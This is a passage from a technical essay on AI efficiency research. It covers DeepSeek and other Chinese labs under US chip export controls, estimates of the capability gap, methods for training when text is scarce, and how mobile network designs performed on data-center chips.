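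Patel and Han argue that much model research matters because it lets developers use more compute, and the techniques that make larger runs possible fit this argument. DeepSeek designed its network for eight times as many chips as it could install. When the company scaled up to V4, training became unstable. The loss jumped suddenly, and the jumps returned after engineers restarted from an earlier point. The engineers had to find new fixes, such as using a slightly older copy of the model's weights to choose experts.

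### Evidence from other laboratories

If a chip shortage led to these methods, laboratories with plenty of chips should have been slower to adopt them. The evidence from mixture of experts is mixed. Mistral, a French company not subject to the controls on China, released Mixtral 8x7B in late 2023, a year before V3. According to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), Mixtral had 46.7 billion parameters and used 13 billion for each token. Alibaba later used mixture of experts in Qwen3. Meta, which had far more chips than DeepSeek, chose a conventional design for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 but had switched to mixture of experts by Llama 4, as *LIMINAL* (2025) describes.

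Mistral's example shows that export controls were not necessary for a developer to adopt mixture of experts, although Mistral also had much less money than the American leaders. Meta's example fits the claim that plentiful compute lets a developer put off saving compute, since Llama 3.1 405B needed almost ten times as many operations per token as V3. But Meta may have preferred a design that was easier to train, and changed its mind once others had published ways to make mixture of experts work. Its switch shows that the method is useful to a laboratory with many chips, but is little evidence of whether such a laboratory would have developed it.

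DeepSeek also built on work from places without a chip shortage. Noam Shazeer, then at Google, proposed sharing keys and values between attention heads in 2019, three years before the export controls. Nvidia had developed software for 8-bit training. V4 uses the Muon training algorithm, which came out of the public contest to train GPT-2 quickly. DeepSeek's most distinctive contributions, latent attention and its versions of sparse and compressed attention, would be a better test of the shortage's effect. But the leading American laboratories don't publish their designs, so outsiders can't tell whether those laboratories use these methods or developed their own equivalents.

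DeepSeek is also an imperfect example of scarcity. It had fewer chips than its American rivals and good reason to economize, but it had far more than most laboratories in the world. Heim and Huang point out that it ran Asia's first cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s. They argue that finding efficient methods can take many chips, and DeepSeek's trillion-token tests of 8-bit training support this. A laboratory with the same reason to economize but only a few dozen chips could not have run those tests.

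## How Chinese laboratories have fared under export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, while American developers have been able to buy as many as they could afford. Comparing the two groups is the closest thing to an experiment on whether better methods can replace chips. The restricted developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). The comparison is imperfect because the rules kept changing, Chinese developers found ways around them, and they could learn from the American models they were competing with.

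### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers that contain them, and certain items for making chips, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with this rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule and ended sales of the H800 to China from November 17, 2023. Since that date, exporters have also needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, even at their foreign offices. BIS restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

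BIS then changed course more than once. In January 2025, its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* extended the controls to model weights as part of a worldwide licensing system. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that BIS also warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American rules. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* loosened the controls by replacing a presumption of denial for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips with case-by-case review.

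Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent chips they were not allowed to buy. BIS had decided in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already banned such rentals, although The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that the rule did not expressly mention them.

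A new rule on remote access took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS says it is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers now need a license to provide advanced chips to any data center that they know will give a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 750 H100s. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Data centers that share workloads count together toward the threshold, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

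The rule also requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Operators that already rent to Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The American broadcaster VOA reported that BIS, in guidance on December 1, gave the deadline as February 17, 2027, and said it would review requests case by case.

At the per-chip speed of DeepSeek-V3's training run, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat it and more than 14 months to pre-train V4-Pro. A Chinese company can still rent enough chips for many experiments, but not enough to train a large flagship model in a reasonable time.

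### Measuring the gap

Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares the hacking skills of closed models with those of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives a more recent estimate, citing Epoch AI.

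| Source | Comparison | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, general index | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro against closed models, hacking | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
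| Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The second and third rows are only indirect evidence about China, because they cover all open-weight models, though many of the best are Chinese. The length of the gap also depends on how researchers convert scores into months. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponds to 8 points on its index, but the American frontier has risen by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that a researcher can compare a Chinese model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth trend line, and each choice gives a different gap.

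Scores are even harder to interpret without dates. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026). By November, the best American model scored 65 points on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model 47, according to Tom's Hardware, though the index's methods had recently changed. The gap also varies by skill. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

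We can convert these gaps into a rough shortfall in effective compute. In the earlier example, effective compute grew twelvefold a year, fourfold from chips and threefold from methods. At that rate, Epoch AI's average gap of seven months for China corresponds to a factor of 12^(7/12), or about 4.3. DeepSeek says it has about a twentieth of the leading American companies' compute. If its methods were equally good, it should be about 14 months behind (ln 20 / ln 12 = 1.2 years). This agrees with DeepSeek's own estimate of 12 to 18 months but is twice Epoch AI's average.

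If Epoch AI's figure is right for DeepSeek too, something has made up for a nearly fivefold shortfall in compute. The explanation could be better methods, but it could also be chips missing from DeepSeek's count, distillation, or benchmarks that overstate the abilities of Chinese models.

### The 2026 releases

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, 16 months after V3, with smaller updates in between. In the company's own tests, V4-Pro scored only slightly below the models its American rivals had released three to six months earlier. An Economist article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *Why DeepSeek’s new model has been met with a shrug*, notes that DeepSeek gave no training cost this time. The article interprets this omission and the long gap between versions as signs that V4 was expensive.

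DeepSeek's published figures suggest that the final training run was not the main reason for the delay. V4-Pro's pre-training took about three times as much compute as V3's. V3's 2,048 chips, running at the same speed, could have completed it in a little over five months, for about $16 million at DeepSeek's earlier rental price. That leaves nearly 11 months for experiments, V4's smaller version and fixing unstable training. The Economist adds, without giving a source, that DeepSeek reportedly tried to train V4 on Huawei's chips and then went back to Nvidia's, which took extra time and money.

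DeepSeek is trying Huawei's chips again for V5, according to unnamed people quoted in a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times. They also say DeepSeek has limited use of its chatbot since mid-November to free up chips for training. Alibaba's plans are better documented, since its chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said the next Qwen models are training on the company's own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

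Domestic chips may be good enough for training but too scarce. Huawei plans to make about 750,000 of its latest chip in 2026. Liang Wenfeng told DeepSeek's investors that a model on the scale of the world's largest would need 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. If the chips are comparable, a year's output would fill fewer than four clusters of that size, with none left for experiments or customers. Huawei's next training chip, the 950DT, performs 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, while Tom's Hardware gives at least 35 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Semafor reported that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has suggested China's cheap energy lets its companies make up for weaker chips by using more of them, but that works only if Huawei can make enough.

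Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 but did not. Unnamed sources told Reuters that the new rule could delay it into 2027, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters.

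If independent tests confirm this, Z.ai has saved a lot of memory, though not necessarily as much training compute. It was still planning the 3-trillion-parameter model, so it apparently doesn't see the new design as a substitute for a larger model.

Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. The company trains on rented chips, mostly abroad. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the usual six-month gap between major releases to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas chips, and that Kimi K4 might not arrive until around mid-2027. Another unnamed source said Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe.

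### Smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation

Chinese developers had more compute than one would expect from the export rules. They bought some chips, including DeepSeek's H800s, legally before the rules tightened and obtained others illegally. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that China has several large clusters built with smuggled hardware, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but that these fall far short of demand. Nobody outside the companies can say how many of these chips were used for any particular model.

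Rented chips are probably a bigger problem for the experiment. Many Chinese laboratories trained models in data centers in places like Malaysia and Indonesia. Their progress from 2023 to 2026 therefore shows what developers can do when they have to rent some of their new chips remotely and are less sure of getting more, rather than what they can do without new chips.

Distillation causes a different error by making a developer's methods look more efficient than they are. A developer that trains on Claude's answers benefits from the compute Anthropic spent on Claude, but its own compute total leaves that out. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had observed nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, which it attributed to Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot.

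If the average exchange were 2,000 tokens long, 200 million exchanges would contain 400 billion tokens, or a little over 1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro. Copied answers on this scale can't replace pre-training, but they would provide a very large number of examples for post-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution made a similar distinction in comments to VOA. He expects American defenses against distillation to affect intermediate releases first, and the loss of rented chips to affect the large pre-training runs behind flagship models.

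Moonshot denies that K3's performance comes from distillation, and told China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't check their evidence in full. However, Reuters' sources say that better defenses have slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot, and that Moonshot has begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is true, distillation gave these laboratories something they could not easily produce themselves.

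All these factors make the gap look smaller than efficiency alone would have made it. A few others would have made DeepSeek's methods look worse than they were. Liang says the company lags in labelled data, and it may have lost time trying to train V4 on Huawei's chips.

### What each view can claim

The evidence best supports the view that compute still determines which laboratories lead. No Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index since 2023. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked computing capacity. The laboratories' efforts to rent chips abroad also suggest that they did not think better methods were enough. But Chinese models trail the leading models by four to seven months, which is a small gap for a country with so much less compute.

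Those who think scarcity makes efficiency research more worthwhile can point to that small gap, the narrowing that AISI measured, and the designs of DeepSeek and Z.ai. But they can't show that scarcity produced the designs, and their argument depends on distillation accounting for only a small part of the catching up.

The view that efficiency gains need growing compute has barely been tested. DeepSeek's training runs grew about threefold between V3 and V4-Pro, and other laboratories could rent more chips each year. Chinese researchers found their methods while their compute was growing, as this view predicts, but so did everyone else, so there is no comparison group without growing compute. The engineers' complaints about slower research also fit the view, but they could reflect a shortage of either good ideas or chips to train finished models.

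### What 2027 could settle

The effect of the November 2026 rule should be easier to isolate than that of earlier rules, because it affects some Chinese laboratories much more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on Nvidia chips in overseas data centers, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. All four face the same defenses against distillation. If Moonshot falls behind Z.ai and DeepSeek during 2027, the likely reason is the loss of rented chips, but if all four slip by similar amounts, the defenses against distillation become a more plausible explanation.

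The size of the gap will also be informative. Suppose China starts seven months behind and its compute stops growing, while American effective compute still grows twelvefold a year. If Chinese methods improve threefold a year, which the first view allows if a laboratory can copy its rivals, the gap grows to about 14 months after one year. If improvement instead slows as the equation for experiment compute predicts with b = 1, the gap grows to about 15 months. To hold the gap at seven months, Chinese laboratories would have to improve their methods twelvefold in a year.

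China's compute will keep growing somewhat, because Huawei is still making chips and BIS may grant some licenses, so the real gap should widen less than this. A gap of a year or more on Epoch AI's index by the end of 2027 would count against the second view. If the gap stayed near seven months after Chinese laboratories lost access to rented chips and distillation was mostly blocked, that would count strongly for the second view and against the other two. The difference between 14 and 15 months is much too small to separate the first view from the third. After two years the difference would be about five months (20 against 25), which researchers might be able to detect. A better test in 2027 would be whether Chinese laboratories with little new compute keep publishing methods that others adopt. If they do, that would count against the third view even if their models fall behind.

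If DeepSeek trains V5 entirely on Huawei's chips and it comes close to the American frontier, that would show that China can replace Nvidia's chips with its own. It would support the second view, that better methods can replace chips, only if DeepSeek also reported the compute it used and the total was far below what American developers needed for a similar model. A weak or late V5 would be ambiguous too, because engineers would also have had to adapt their software to unfamiliar hardware. Kimi K4 would be easier to interpret. It would be evidence against the first view if it appeared in January 2027, on Moonshot's usual schedule and without overseas chips, and evidence for it if it appeared in the middle of the year, soon after Moonshot had found enough chips in Europe.

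## When training data runs short before compute does

A laboratory can run out of useful text while it still has chips to spare. Methods that get more from each token then become worth researching, even if they take far more operations. Under a compute limit, by contrast, researchers want to get more from each operation and can use as much text as they like.

Saving compute often conflicts with saving data. Chinchilla's recipe saved compute but used 4.7 times as much text as Gopher's, so a developer with a fixed supply of text could not have copied it. The most data-efficient methods use thousands of times more compute than an ordinary run on the same text.

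### How much text is left

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% and the compute used for pre-training grows fourfold. FineWeb, a public collection of cleaned web pages, holds 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Repetition Mismatch* (2026). DeepSeek trained its V4-Pro model on 33 trillion tokens.

Forecasts of when text will run out have changed. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) cited an estimate that high-quality English text would be exhausted by 2024. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers put the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to have used all of it some time between 2026 and 2032.

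The exact size of the stock has a fairly small effect on when data runs short. At 20 tokens per parameter, a single pass over U tokens takes 6 × (U/20) × U = 0.3U² FLOP. I call this a balanced pass. FineWeb is enough for a balanced pass of 10²⁶ FLOP, and 300 trillion tokens would be enough for one of 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If compute grows fivefold a year, the text needed grows 2.2-fold a year, so a stock three times larger would delay the shortage by only 1.4 years. If compute stopped growing, the need for text would stop growing too, which would ease the shortage.

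### Mixture of experts uses more text

Some methods that save compute make training data run short sooner. With the compute used to pre-train V4-Pro, a single pass over the data that balanced model size against the amount of data would need 5.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used nearly six times as many, partly because longer training lets developers serve a smaller model.

The experts may also need more text. In DeepSeek-V3, the average expert learns from only one token in 32. V3 had 400 training tokens per active parameter but only 22 per parameter overall, close to the usual 20. If the total number of parameters determines how much text a model needs, a mixture-of-experts model uses less compute than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters but needs just as much text. The experiments on repeated data described below used networks without experts, so they can't show which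 count matters.

### What a repeated token is worth

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. Muennighoff and colleagues derived a formula for what this achieves. Suppose a model makes one pass over U unique tokens and then repeats them R times, and each repetition is worth a fraction 1 − δ of the one before. The effective data D′, meaning the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful, is

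D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)ᴿU

The terms after the first add up to U × R\* × (1 − (1 − δ)ᴿ), where R\* = (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, (1 − δ)ᴿ is close to e^(−R/R\*), which gives

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

D′ replaces D in the Chinchilla law. It never exceeds U × (1 + R\*), however often the model trains on the same text. Muennighoff and colleagues fitted the formula to 182 training runs and found that R\* was about 15.4, so each repetition is worth about 6% less than the one before. The table applies the formula to 1 trillion unique tokens. Its last column uses their exponent of 0.353 to show how much of the loss from limited data the extra passes remove.

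| Passes | Tokens processed | Effective data | Loss from limited data falls by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 trillion | 1 trillion | 0% |
| 4 | 4 trillion | 3.7 trillion | 37% |
| 16 | 16 trillion | 10.6 trillion | 57% |
| 40 | 40 trillion | 15.2 trillion | 62% |
| No limit | No limit | 16.4 trillion | 63% |

Training a model with four passes over the same text is nearly as good as training it with one pass over four times as much text. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with a model of 8.7 billion parameters. Its loss was only 0.5% higher after four passes over 44 billion tokens than after one pass over 178 billion.

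The row for 40 passes is too optimistic. In this formula, extra passes can stop helping but never hurt, whereas real models eventually overfit, memorizing the training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Muennighoff and colleagues left some overfitted runs out of their fit, and they report that the formula badly underestimates the loss of models that failed after 44 passes.

Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore treat repeated tokens as fresh and add a separate penalty for overfitting. In the simplest version, the penalty is P × R × N/U, where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Repetition therefore raises the predicted loss more when the model is large and the text is small. This version predicts losses better than the older formula, even on Muennighoff and colleagues' data.

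Muennighoff and colleagues recommended spending extra compute mainly on more passes over the data, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models with fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the Chinchilla law, which the earlier group had taken from another team's training runs. When the constants are fitted to the earlier group's own single-pass runs, the two analyses agree.

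*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) keeps the idea of effective data but lets R\* vary with model size and the amount of text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters. In their fit, the two effects of model size almost cancel, so R\* depends mainly on the amount of text. R\* is about 20 for 200 million tokens but below 1 for 1 trillion. Unlimited passes over a trillion tokens would then be worth less than 2 trillion fresh tokens, compared with 16.4 trillion in the table.

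That extrapolates far beyond the 30 billion unique tokens in their largest runs, and their exponents are uncertain. But it is a serious reason for caution about the rest of the evidence, because most experiments on data efficiency use a few hundred million tokens, the scale at which repeating data works best.

### Regularization and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get from 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With the usual settings, both more passes over the text and more parameters eventually made the model worse. The main cause was too little weight decay. Weight decay shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step, which makes memorizing harder. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one. With it, loss kept falling as they enlarged the model to 1.4 billion parameters, 140 times the size given by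 the Chinchilla balance for that amount of text.

They then trained several models that differed only in their random starting points and the order of the training text, and averaged their predictions. This ensemble does better than any of its members because each model learns somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the researchers expected from a single model of any size.

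| Recipe on 200 million tokens | Projected best loss | Text saved, projected | Text saved by the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29× | 2.09× |
| Ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17× | 3.75× |

The 5.17 figure assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. Kim and colleagues got it by fitting one curve to the ensembles, a second to the limits of the first, and a third to compare amounts of text. Their 3.75-fold saving came from five models of 1.4 billion parameters each and is more trustworthy. If each model was trained for 16 passes over the text, in line with their rule of thumb for ensembles, training used about 11,000 times as much compute as one balanced pass.

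An ensemble also takes more compute to run, since every member has to process every query. Distillation removes most of that extra compute. Kim and colleagues trained one model of 300 million parameters on a mixture of the original text and text generated by an ensemble of eight such models. This student kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage over the best single model. A student taught by a single model of its own size also did better than its teacher. Earlier studies had found that training on a model's own output makes models worse, and Kim and colleagues think that mixing in the real text prevented this.

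Kim and colleagues expect the savings to persist with more text, because the recipes improved at similar rates between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt this, at least for the part of the gain that comes from repetition. A test on mathematics was encouraging, though the comparison was not quite fair. Kim and colleagues continued training a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models scored 40.6% on average, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens. But they had tuned the batch size for the smaller dataset, which alone added almost 4 points, while the model trained on the full text kept its original settings.

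### A contest with a fixed amount of text

The contest to train GPT-2 quickly now has an opposite, called Slowrun. Entrants get 100 million tokens from FineWeb and unlimited compute, and the lowest loss on unseen text wins. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach developed largely at Q Labs, the company that runs the contest.

The baseline is an ensemble of eight models with 1.8 billion parameters, each trained for 32 passes. It does as well as an ordinary training recipe with about ten times the text. Q0 gets more models out of each run by lowering the learning rate every two passes until the model settles, saving a copy, and raising the rate again so that the model moves on to a different solution. Q0 also trains each later copy to imitate the one before it, which makes each one better. It then sets each copy's weight by testing the copies on text that none of them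 has seen.

Mandal and colleagues matched the baseline after about 56 passes in total, while the baseline took 256. With all 256 passes, the data saving rose from about 10-fold to 12-fold. With 960 passes, which took nearly four times the compute, it reached only 12.9-fold. The clearest gain from q0 is in compute, which researchers still have to save even when text is the main limit.

### Diffusion models

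Most language models are autoregressive. They predict each token from the ones before it, so every pass over a text repeats the same predictions. Masked diffusion models learn to fill in tokens hidden at random positions, so the predictions change with each pass. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) argues that diffusion models therefore gain more from repeated data and outperform autoregressive models when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. Lovelace and colleagues cite another 2025 study, by Ni and colleagues, which also found that the training objective affects how much training data can usefully be repeated.

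The main objection is that the result depends on how well the autoregressive model is trained. Kim and colleagues showed that standard weight decay is far too weak for repeated text, so an autoregressive model with standard settings will overfit early and make the diffusion model look better. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by studying both autoregressive and diffusion training on a fixed body of text, with unlimited compute and improved regularization. The 12.9-fold saving in Slowrun also came from autoregressive models. To show that diffusion is the better choice when data is limited, a diffusion model would need to beat a strongly regularized ensemble at the same compute.

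### Synthetic data

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing text. Qin and colleagues cite studies in which rephrased web pages made pre-training about three times as fast, or five to ten times as fast when they made up about 30% of the mixture. Those figures measure compute saved, not how much fresh text a rewritten page can replace.

Qin and colleagues compared training on paraphrased documents with repeating the originals. They had a model with 1.7 billion parameters rewrite each document up to 16 times, in forms such as questions and answers, tables or mathematics problems. At 20 tokens per parameter, paraphrases helped more than plain repetition for models below about 50 million parameters and less for models above about 190 million. By extrapolation, they would be nearly useless for models of 7 billion parameters or more.

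They left out the compute used for rewriting. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, or 3.4 billion for their rewriting model, while training a 50-million-parameter model on that token takes 0.3 billion. So where paraphrasing worked best, generating the text took over 11 times as much compute as training on it. The rewriting model had also learned from its own large body of text, so part of the benefit was distillation from data the smaller model never saw.

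This is weak evidence against synthetic data at the frontier, because it covers only one small rewriting model and four styles. A stronger model can add reasoning or solve new problems, which rewriting alone doesn't do. Other kinds of real data can also help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to English text could help as much as doubling the number of English tokens, even on tests of ordinary language.

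### Whether data will stop progress

Lovelace and colleagues say that data is already the bottleneck. Raw text is abundant, but developers now filter it heavily and repeat the best parts, and good text on specialized subjects is much scarcer. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) agrees that limited text has somewhat reduced the gains from larger pre-training runs. But it points out that progress kept up in 2025 because developers turned to reinforcement learning, and it predicts that AI systems that do AI research will find ways around later shortages too.

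On quantity, he argues that better software, by definition, gets the same capability from less compute and less data. Researchers can also reuse the same text in every experiment, so more experiments don't require more text. He is right about experiments, but better software doesn't always reduce the need for data. Chinchilla's recipe and mixture of experts both count as software progress, and both saved compute while using more text.

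He takes data quality more seriously. Developers have improved their data by filtering web pages, paying experts for demonstrations and building exercises from existing software, all of which draw on what people already know. Once AI systems surpass the best human researchers, they would have to create better examples from scratch. They would also lack tutorials and code for new techniques, which they had in abundance when learning today's. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. If every step takes 50% longer, any step that would have been faster than the previous one will still be faster.

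That conclusion requires the handicap to stay about the same at every step. If good examples become steadily harder to create, each step could take longer than the last. The author replies that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and that reinforcement learning already produces work better than people's. This is convincing for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but less so for judgments about which research to pursue, where the answer may take months to arrive. He also acknowledges that data on good research taste is scarce.

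### When data and compute are both fixed

When compute and text are both limited, the useful measure is the ratio of the compute a developer has to the compute needed for a balanced pass over its text. Below a ratio of 1, text isn't scarce and only compute-saving methods matter. The table gives the ratio at which researchers tested each data-saving method. The results use different measures, so readers can compare only the ratios across methods. Perplexity is a version of the loss, and lower is better.

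| Method | Compute relative to a balanced pass | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four passes (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 16 | Loss 0.5% higher than with fresh text |
| Larger model, three passes instead of ten (Lovelace and colleagues) | 270 | Perplexity 17.7 instead of 20.4 |
| Weight decay ten times the standard (Lovelace and colleagues) | 530 | Perplexity 20.3 instead of 23.1 |
| Ensemble of five (Kim and colleagues) | About 11,000 | 3.75 times less text |
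| Q0 with 56 passes (Mandal and colleagues) | About 20,000 | About 10 times less text |

Repeating the data for a few passes remains useful under almost any compute limit, but strong weight decay does not, because it makes a model slightly worse when it sees each token only once. Lovelace and colleagues predicted that strong weight decay would start to help at a ratio of about 170 for 250 million tokens and 130 for 500 million, and their tests roughly confirmed this. Above that level, whether more compute helps at all depends on weight decay. On 250 million tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP lowered perplexity from 21.7 to 20.3 with strong weight decay, but raised it from 22.9 to 23.1 with the standard setting.

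A frontier laboratory limited to 10²⁷ FLOP per training run, with only FineWeb to train on, would have a ratio of about 10. It could repeat the data a few times and would gain little from the other methods. If it trained only on the best trillion tokens, the ratio would be about 3,000, and strong weight decay and perhaps small ensembles would become worthwhile, provided that results from a few hundred million tokens hold at a trillion.

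Developers working in smaller languages are more likely to run short of text than compute. Muennighoff and colleagues say that filtering leaves around 100 million tokens of web text in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Eight H100s could train q0 for 56 passes over that much text in about five hours, so even a university with very little compute could run nearly every method in the table.

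## What became of neural networks designed for phones

A phone has a small battery and much less memory and processing power than a data center, so researchers who design neural networks for phones have worked within tight limits for years. Some of their methods spread to the largest models and others did not, which helps show whether efficiency research done under scarcity is useful at scale. The comparison is imperfect because a phone limits the compute for running a network, not for training it. Many of these researchers worked at Google and could train their networks in its data centers.

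### Fewer operations per layer

Each layer of an image network holds many channels, each a grid of numbers that records where a particular feature appears. An ordinary convolution with k × k filters combines all M input channels to produce each of N output channels. On a grid of F × F positions, this takes k² × M × N × F² multiplications.

Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, split this work into two steps, together called a depthwise separable convolution. The depthwise step applies one k × k filter to each channel separately, which takes k² × M × F² multiplications. The pointwise step then mixes the channels at each position, which takes M × N × F². Dividing the sum of the two by the cost of the ordinary convolution gives

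1/N + 1/k²

With 3 × 3 filters and 256 output channels, a depthwise separable convolution uses 1/256 + 1/9 = 0.115 of the operations of a standard convolution, or about 8.7 times fewer. Across the whole MobileNet, replacing standard convolutions with depthwise separable ones cut multiplications per image from 4,866 million to 569 million and lowered ImageNet accuracy from 71.7% to 70.6%.

Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, tried to extend these savings to very large networks. They used an automated search to find a small network, built from blocks of depthwise and pointwise layers, that combined high accuracy with few operations. They then enlarged it in steps, each multiplying the number of layers by 1.2, the number of channels by 1.1 and the side length of the image by 1.15. Operations grow in proportion to the number of layers and to the squares of the other two, so each step roughly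 doubles them (1.2 × 1.1² × 1.15² ≈ 1.92).

At about 1.8 billion operations, a network enlarged by this balanced rule reached 81.1% accuracy, while networks enlarged in only one dimension reached at most 79.1%. The largest version, B7, matched the accuracy of the best convolutional network of the time with 8.4 times fewer parameters. The smaller B1 was more accurate than ResNet-152, a standard network, and used 16 times fewer operations. But it ran only 5.7 times faster in Tan and Le's test on a single core of an ordinary processor.

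### Why data-center chips gained less

Moving data can take a chip longer than doing the arithmetic, as it did in attention before FlashAttention. *FiDO* (2022) gives the usual formula, in which the actual speed is either the chip's peak speed or its memory bandwidth times the number of operations per byte, whichever is smaller. Google's TPU-v3 chip can do 123 trillion operations a second and move 900 gigabytes a second, so it needs to do about 137 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. Nvidia's A100 needs to do 208.

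The formula shows what depthwise layers lose. Suppose the chip uses 16-bit numbers and reads each input and writes each output once, so it moves about 4 bytes per output number. This ignores the filters, which are small compared with a large batch of images. The last column gives the shortest possible time on a TPU-v3, with the ordinary convolution set at 100.

| Layer with 256 channels in and out | Operations per output number | Operations per byte | Shortest time |
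|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 3 × 3 | 4,608 | 1,152 | 100 |
| Depthwise 3 × 3 | 18 | 4.5 | 12 |
| Pointwise | 512 | 128 | 12 |

The ordinary convolution does 8.7 times as much arithmetic as the depthwise and pointwise layers together, but the pair is at best 4.2 times faster. The depthwise layer does 3% of the pair's arithmetic but takes half of their combined time. Splitting the convolution in two also doubles the data the chip moves, because it must write out the intermediate result and read it back.

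Depthwise layers also leave most of the chip's arithmetic units idle. A TPU-v3 multiplies matrices on a grid of 128 × 128 units. In *A Full-Stack Search Technique for Domain Optimized Deep Learning Accelerators*, Zhang, Huda and colleagues (2021) calculate that a 3 × 3 depthwise filter can fill at most 9 of every 128. When they ran EfficientNet-B7 on the chip, depthwise layers accounted for 5% of the operations and 65.3% of the running time. The whole network reached 14.8% of the chip's peak speed. These figures imply that the depthwise layers ran at about 1% of peak and the other convolutions at about 41%.

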